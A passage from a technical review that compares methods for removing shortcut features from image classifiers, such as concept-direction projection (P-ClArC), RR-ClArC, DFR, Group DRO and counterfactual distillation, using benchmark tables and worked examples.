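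On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6% at the best layer, and at seven of the 12 layers it didn't change. On CelebA, where the task was to classify gender and the shortcut was blond hair, it rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Muting the network's own neurons by the same rule had no effect on Waterbirds and added at most about one point on CelebA, so the finer features helped a little.

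Joseph and colleagues then tried a looser rule that allowed the other groups to lose up to 4% accuracy. The best results rose to 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Most of the possible gain on Waterbirds therefore came with lower accuracy for other groups. Those groups may have lost accuracy partly because they had benefited from the shortcut, but the muted units may also have carried task features.

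Muting worked better against written words. CLIP may classify a picture as a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on it. To find the units for text, Joseph and colleagues added words to ImageNet pictures and compared them with the unedited versions, so that only the text differed. They then muted 495 units, about 1% of the total. Accuracy on three sets of pictures with misleading words rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, a direct measure of collateral damage, fell by only 0.7 points.

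### Singular vectors of CLIP's weights

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) point out that SAEs trained on similar data can learn entirely different units. A unit may also stay at zero on some images of its concept because a more specific unit responds instead. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), splits CLIP's weights and needs no training or labelled images.

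CLIP's image network contains attention heads, which copy information from one part of the image to another and are unrelated to the classifier head discussed so far. Each attention head has a weight matrix *W* that determines what it copies. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum:

*W* = *σ*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub>ᵀ + *σ*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub>ᵀ + …

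For each term, the attention head takes the input's component along *u*<sub>*i*</sub>, multiplies it by the singular value *σ*<sub>*i*</sub>, and adds that amount of *v*<sub>*i*</sub> to its output. If an input has a component of 1 along both *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, and the singular values are 3 and 2, the output is 3*v*<sub>1</sub> + 2*v*<sub>2</sub>. Setting *σ*<sub>1</sub> to zero leaves 2*v*<sub>2</sub>.

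SITH names each *v*<sub>*i*</sub> by approximating it with a few concepts from a large dictionary, using CLIP's vectors for their names. It favours concepts similar to those already chosen, so that the list is coherent. One vector's list consists of "ocean beach", "surf culture" and three places in California.

Gentile and colleagues applied this to the last four layers, which have 4,096 singular vectors in total. A language model rated each vector's list of concepts from 1 to 5 for how closely it related to backgrounds or locations. They set the singular value to zero for every vector rated 3 or higher, then tested the edited network on Waterbirds. The table shows accuracy in percent.

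| Edit | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular values set to zero | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole attention heads removed (TextSpan) | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background singular values set to zero (SITH) | 82.7 | 70.6 |

TextSpan is an earlier method that describes each attention head as a whole, based on its activations on a large set of images. Removing whole attention heads gives a 20.1-point gain in the worst group, compared with 22.7 points for SITH, so working with finer parts adds at most 2.6 points. This difference may instead come from the different ways the two methods choose what to remove.

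SITH doesn't select vectors by their correlation with the shortcut, so a feature can't be selected just because it co-occurs with water in Waterbirds. But a single vector can still combine the background with other features, partly because singular vectors are always at right angles. Suppose an attention head adds the shortcut along (1, 0) and the task feature along (0.6, 0.8), with equal strength and in response to perpendicular inputs. The singular vectors are then (0.89, 0.45), which is halfway between the two features, and (0.45, −0.89). Each mixes the two features equally, so setting either singular value to zero damages the task feature and leaves part of the shortcut.

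Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, split CLIP's output vectors for images rather than its weights. They rotate the singular vectors until each image has large values on only a few of them, which makes the vectors easier to interpret. They report that removing background concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 22.6% on a common shortcut dataset. Their proof that the rotation finds the true concepts assumes that concepts occur independently, but a shortcut and the features that co-occur with it are not independent.

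### Whether finer parts avoid the damage

In their shortcut experiments, Ahsan et al. and Gentile et al. both report only group accuracies on two-class tasks and do not measure the loss on correlated features. This gap matters more for CLIP, because people use it for many tasks. Removing a network's background vectors might help it distinguish waterbirds from landbirds but make it worse at recognising beaches or forests.

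Gentile and colleagues checked for side effects when they used SITH to remove unsafe concepts such as nudity and violence. With safe queries, CLIP's success at finding the right image for a text fell from 75.1% to 74.5%, and its success at finding the right text for an image rose from 77.0% to 77.3%. The removal did little damage, but it also did little to make retrieval safer. With unsafe queries, success at finding the safe counterpart rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for texts and from 38.9% to 40.4% for images.

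Language-model researchers have a more suitable test, called targeted probe perturbation. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, they train a separate detector for each of several classes, mute the SAE units that matter most for one class, and measure every detector's accuracy again. Ideally, only the detector for that class gets worse. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a related test, which mutes units for a shortcut such as gender and checks whether a classifier can still predict a person's profession. This test measures damage to the task but not to other concepts.

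An engineer could apply targeted probe perturbation to a skin lesion classifier by suppressing the units that respond to plasters, then retesting the detectors for other features, such as young skin and hair.

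## Direction removal compared with retraining

P-ClArC can leave a network's weights unchanged, including those that learned to use the shortcut. The alternative is to train the network further until it stops using the shortcut. Retraining can avoid some of the damage caused by projection, but it needs suitable images and can cause other damage.

### A penalty on the concept direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, use the concept direction during training instead of deleting it. Their method, Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), penalises the network if its class scores change when an activation moves along *v*:

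*L* = *L*<sub>class</sub> + λ (∇<sub>*a*</sub>[*m* · head(*a*)] · *v*)²

*L*<sub>class</sub> is the usual classification loss, λ is the strength of the penalty, ∇<sub>*a*</sub> is the gradient with respect to the activation, and *m* is a list with one number per class. As in A-ClArC, the layers up to the chosen one stay frozen.

An engineer can use *m* to correct only some classes. With a 1 for "horse" and a 0 for "zebra", the horse score has to stop depending on stripes, but the zebra score can still depend on them. Using a 1 for every class works poorly for correcting all of them, because opposite effects cancel. If a step along *v* raises one score by 2 and lowers another by 2, the sum is 0 and there is no penalty, even though the gap between the scores has changed by 4. Dreyer and colleagues therefore pick 1 or −1 at random for each class and image, which in this example makes the penalty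 0 half of the time and 16 otherwise.

For a linear head with weights *w*, the penalty is (*w* · *v*)², so a very large λ forces *w* to be perpendicular to *v*. Refitting a linear head after P-ClArC allows the same classifiers, because the component of *w* along *v* then only adds a constant. A badly estimated direction is therefore a problem for RR-ClArC too. With the learned direction (0.8, 0.6) from the running example, both methods lead to weights proportional to (−0.6, 0.8), so the shortcut lowers the class score.

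A clear advantage of RR-ClArC over any projection is that it doesn't change the activations. If someone reuses the layer for another task, all of its information about stripes is still there.

Dreyer and colleagues tested 12 combinations of network and dataset. They fine-tuned every network for ten passes through the data and applied P-ClArC only afterwards, so the network's head stayed fixed after the projection. In eight combinations, P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.1 points. The table shows the results for the other four, in percent. The shortcuts were collars in CelebA (rare among blond people), extra brightness in the bone X-rays, and a nearly invisible message hidden in the pixel values of the ISIC photographs.

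| Network and dataset | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, P-ClArC | Clean, RR-ClArC | With shortcut, uncorrected | With shortcut, P-ClArC | With shortcut, RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CelebA | 93.7 | 56.6 | 93.6 | 82.8 | 60.8 | 92.6 |
| ResNet18, ISIC2019 | 81.8 | 60.8 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 59.9 | 71.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Bone Age | 78.2 | 65.2 | 77.6 | 44.3 | 35.1 | 70.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ISIC2019 | 84.2 | 19.7 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 29.6 | 75.6 |

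On images with the shortcut, RR-ClArC had the best accuracy in all 12 combinations, tying with P-ClArC in one. It never lost more than 5.5 points of accuracy on clean images, but in seven of the 12 combinations its clean accuracy was lower than P-ClArC's, by up to 4.8 points. P-ClArC often causes no measurable loss of clean accuracy, but it can reduce it drastically.

Another experiment tested whether a correction harms classes for which the concept is a valid feature. The researchers added timestamps to ImageNet pictures of tench, a fish. Timestamps also raise the scores of other classes, such as "digital clock". In VGG16, P-ClArC clearly lowered accuracy on these classes. RR-ClArC preserved accuracy when its penalty covered only the tench score, but when the penalty covered every class, it lowered accuracy about as much as P-ClArC did.

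### Retraining on balanced groups

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the final layer, on a small set of images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the class (Kirichenko, 2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). It doesn't use a concept direction. The method assumes that the network has already learned the task feature but gives the shortcut too much weight. In the running example, retraining on balanced data would move the head's weights from (1, 1) towards (0, 1), because the shortcut would no longer help.

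DFR retrains only the final layer, so it can't recover a feature that layer doesn't receive. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the final layer. They retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

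Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) usually trains the whole network from the start. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, while Group DRO tries to minimise the loss of the worst group:

minimise over the network's weights: max(*L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub>, *L*<sub>3</sub>, *L*<sub>4</sub>)

where *L*<sub>*g*</sub> is the average loss in group *g*. In practice, the algorithm trains on all four groups at once and gives more weight to those with high losses.

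Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the few images in a rare group, because their loss then falls to zero without the network learning the task feature. It therefore needs strong limits on the size of the weights. It can also add *C*/√*n*<sub>*g*</sub> to each group's loss, where *n*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number of images in the group and *C* is an adjustable constant. This addition is seven times as large for a group of 8 images as for a group of 392.

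### Retraining on edited images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the images that are missing from the training data. As Delzer and Bender describe it, one round has four steps:

1. A generative model edits each image as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, either a human expert or a second classifier, judges whether the edited image really belongs to the new class.
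3. If it doesn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains further on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose a classifier calls a melanoma benign when the generator draws a plaster beside it. The teacher still labels the lesion malignant, so CFKD adds the image to the training data as a malignant lesion with a plaster. Delzer and Bender cite earlier tests in which CFKD worked even when the original data contained no exceptions to the shortcut.

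### Five methods on nine small datasets

Delzer and Bender compared DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on ResNet18 classifiers trained on five kinds of image:

- **Squares:** artificial pictures in which the classifier must tell dark red squares from bright ones. The shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling:** faces with a watermark whose opacity is the shortcut.
- **CelebA Blond:** faces in which gender is the shortcut for hair colour.
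- **Camelyon17:** the tissue images described earlier, with the hospital's colour cast as the shortcut.
- **Follicles:** microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The number of cell layers defines the stage, and the size of the follicle is the shortcut.

Follicles has 1,507 images and a natural correlation. The other four datasets each have 800 training images and 200 validation images, and come in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agrees with the class in 98% of images, leaving two rare groups with eight training images and two validation images each. In the asymmetric version, half of one class has the shortcut but only 2% of the other does, leaving one rare group of the same size.

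The table gives average group accuracy followed by worst group accuracy, in percent. All methods that need shortcut labels had the true ones.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
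| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
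| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Across the nine rows, CFKD raised average group accuracy by a mean of 19.4 points, RR-ClArC by 14.3, P-ClArC by 10.6, Group DRO by 6.6 and DFR by 4.2. Mean worst-group accuracy was about equal for P-ClArC (47.9%) and Group DRO (48.4%).

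P-ClArC was the only one of the five methods that never lowered average or worst group accuracy. Of the three methods that Delzer and Bender class as explanation-based (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD), only P-ClArC improved the average on every dataset. Group DRO also did so, but its worst group accuracy fell on symmetric Smiling.

Some of P-ClArC's improvements are tiny, though. Its average accuracy rose from 51.1% to 78.6% on symmetric Squares, but only from 72.7% to 74.4% on symmetric Blond. Worst group accuracy on symmetric Blond rose from 38.2% to 38.8%, which is one more correct answer among the 165 test images in the smallest group. Gender shows in many separate cues, so a single direction estimated from a few exceptions probably captures little of it.

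Retraining can also harm groups the network used to handle well. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network classified nearly every image in the two common groups correctly. After Group DRO, its average accuracy on those two groups is at most about 72%, because the four group accuracies add up to about 245% and none is below 50.3%. Plots of the decision boundary show P-ClArC correcting many images from the rare groups without this loss.

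### How much the comparison can settle

Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the layers after the projection in every P-ClArC experiment, so their results don't show what removal does with a frozen head. They also didn't test a network with the same fine-tuning and no projection, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from deleting the direction. Dreyer and colleagues had earlier tested P-ClArC with the head kept fixed after the projection. Those tests are more relevant to removal without retraining, and P-ClArC looks much worse in them.

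DFR was at a disadvantage because on every dataset except Follicles it had only 32 images, eight per group, all from the network's own training data. The network already classified them almost perfectly in most cases, leaving few errors to learn from. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images. The network initially classified 81.6% of these correctly, and DFR raised average accuracy by 10.2 points. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that held-out images, which DFR's developers recommend, would probably have helped. Group DRO had the same problem because it started from the trained network, which had already memorised the images.

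CFKD had extra help from a teacher, a classifier trained on a version of the data with equal groups, where the shortcut didn't predict the class. Delzer and Bender use this teacher as a stand-in for a human expert, which is reasonable if experts can classify the edited images well. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so the study is not an independent test of it. CFKD's failure on asymmetric Camelyon17 remains unexplained because the researchers couldn't tell whether the edited tissue images were realistic.

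Choosing the settings for each method was another source of error, because with two validation images per rare group, a poor network could get both right by luck. On asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC was applied after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it was applied after the sixth. Conditional removal with R-ClArC might have done better than P-ClArC, but it appeared too late to be included in the study.

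A repeat experiment gives some idea of how noisy the accuracies are. On asymmetric Squares, P-ClArC's average accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 76.2% when Delzer and Bender reran it with shortcut labels that were at least 98.4% correct in every group. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC rose from 79.6% to 86.8% with similarly accurate labels. Gaps of less than about nine points within a row of the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

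### Getting shortcut labels from heatmaps

The labels for the repeat experiments came from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts images by how the network seems to have classified them. It first computes a heatmap for each image that shows which parts of the image, or which channels of a later layer, contributed to the prediction. It then measures the similarity of two heatmaps *h*<sub>*i*</sub> and *h*<sub>*j*</sub>, for instance as

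*s*<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(−‖*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub>‖² / 2σ²)

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. SpRAy connects each heatmap to its most similar neighbours and uses this network of connections to give every image a short list of coordinates. Images with similar heatmaps end up close together. If one cluster of "horse" pictures has heatmaps centred on the watermark and another has heatmaps centred on the animal, a person can label the clusters accordingly.

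SpRAy worked well on Squares, where the shortcut is simple. On symmetric Smiling, it labelled 30 non-smiling faces as having the unusual kind of watermark, but only six did. It gave no usable labels for either version of Blond, where the images often clustered by background colour instead of gender. On symmetric Camelyon17, it detected a black bar across a few images from one hospital instead of the colour cast. Delzer and Bender obtained usable labels for five of the nine datasets.

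Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, so the researchers drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many layers and settings. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results.

With SpRAy's labels, P-ClArC still raised average accuracy on all five datasets, although worst group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17 fell from 42.1% to 32.2%. RR-ClArC was less reliable with these labels. On Follicles, its average accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 79.8% with true labels and 72.5% without correction. On symmetric Smiling, it dropped from 68.7% to 57.0% because wrong labels in the validation set led to the choice of a worse network. One of the other 19 best candidates would have nearly matched the accuracy reached with true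 labels.

### Suppressing one shortcut can expose another

All of these datasets were designed around one shortcut, but real images often contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found on UrbanCars and ImageNet that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. The paper proposes a method, Last Layer Ensemble, to deal with several shortcuts without this effect. UrbanCars is rather artificial because its images are fully generated and its shortcuts have fixed positions and sizes (*MiMu*, 2025).

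Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how the effect can arise in a linear classifier, even if the weight on the other shortcut stays the same. In this model, a feature that agrees with the class in a fraction *p* of training images contributes ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) to the score of the correct class when it agrees, and subtracts the same amount when it disagrees. Take invented figures for a bird classifier:

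| Feature | Agrees with the class | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Bird (task feature) | 88% | 1.99 |
| Background | 92% | 2.44 |
| Watermark | 80% | 1.39 |

A bird on a misleading background but with a helpful watermark scores 1.99 − 2.44 + 1.39 = 0.94, so the classifier labels it correctly. If an engineer makes the classifier ignore the watermark, the score drops to −0.45 and the label is wrong, because the watermark no longer offsets the background, whose weight hasn't changed. For a bird with a misleading background and a misleading watermark, the same change improves the score from −1.84 to −0.45. Alavi proves that in this model, worst-group accuracy can't fall when the classifier learns to ignore another shortcut, provided the groups include every combination of misleading shortcuts.

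In simulations with 19,200 combinations of suppressed shortcuts and image groups, 99.4% of the theory's predictions about whether accuracy would rise or fall were correct. Deep networks trained on synthetic and real images also showed the predicted pattern.

Projecting the exact watermark direction out of a frozen linear head would likewise remove the 1.39 points that compensated for the background. Accuracy may therefore fall after a projection because the correction has exposed another shortcut, even if the task feature is undamaged. Checking for this requires test groups for each known shortcut.

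Alavi's analysis also covers edited training images with wrong labels, which are a risk in CFKD. If the generator turns healthy tissue into tumour tissue and the teacher misses the change, the image joins the training data with the label "healthy". In the linear model, all groups stay correct as long as the share of such mistakes is below

δ\* = (*p* − σ(*R*)) / (2*p* − 1)

where *p* is how often the task feature agrees with the class, *R* is the sum of the contributions of all shortcuts that the edits don't address, and σ(*R*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*R*</sup>). If *p* is 95% and no shortcut remains, the limit is 50%. If one remains that agrees with the class 90% of the time, the limit drops to (0.95 − 0.90) / 0.90 ≈ 5.6%.

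### Labels, data and computing time

The methods differ in what they require from the engineer. The last column gives the training effort that Delzer and Bender report, where one pass means going through the training images once.

| Method | Shortcut labels | Images required | What it trains | Training effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC | For a sample of images | One class with and without the shortcut | Nothing, or the layers after the projection | At most 25 passes |
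| RR-ClArC | For a sample of images | One class with and without the shortcut | The layers after the chosen one | Over 200 passes in some cases |
| DFR | For a balanced set | All four groups | The final layer | A few passes |
| Group DRO | For all training and validation images | All four groups | The whole network | Often several hundred passes |
| CFKD | None | Rare groups can be empty | The final layer and an image generator | The most computation of the five |

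P-ClArC and RR-ClArC take more work than training alone suggests, because an engineer has to search for a good layer and other settings. Each trial of P-ClArC usually took only a minute or two. RR-ClArC has more settings, and small changes to them could alter its accuracy drastically. Dreyer and colleagues found that RR-ClArC's penalty made training a VGG16 about 20% slower, while Delzer and Bender measured a slowdown of 10% to 100% for each pass, depending on the layer. Group DRO never took more than two hours on these small datasets, but hundreds of passes over a large dataset would be slow.

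CFKD relies on a teacher's judgements instead of shortcut labels. Delzer and Bender generated four edited versions of each training and validation image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. If the teacher were a pathologist, judging them all could easily take longer than labelling the original 1,000 images by colour cast.

Some datasets also lack the images that certain methods need. No malignant lesion in the ISIC archive images has a plaster, so someone would have to paste plasters into photographs of melanomas before using DFR or Group DRO. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC could estimate the plaster direction from the benign images alone, and CFKD might be able to generate images of melanomas with plasters.
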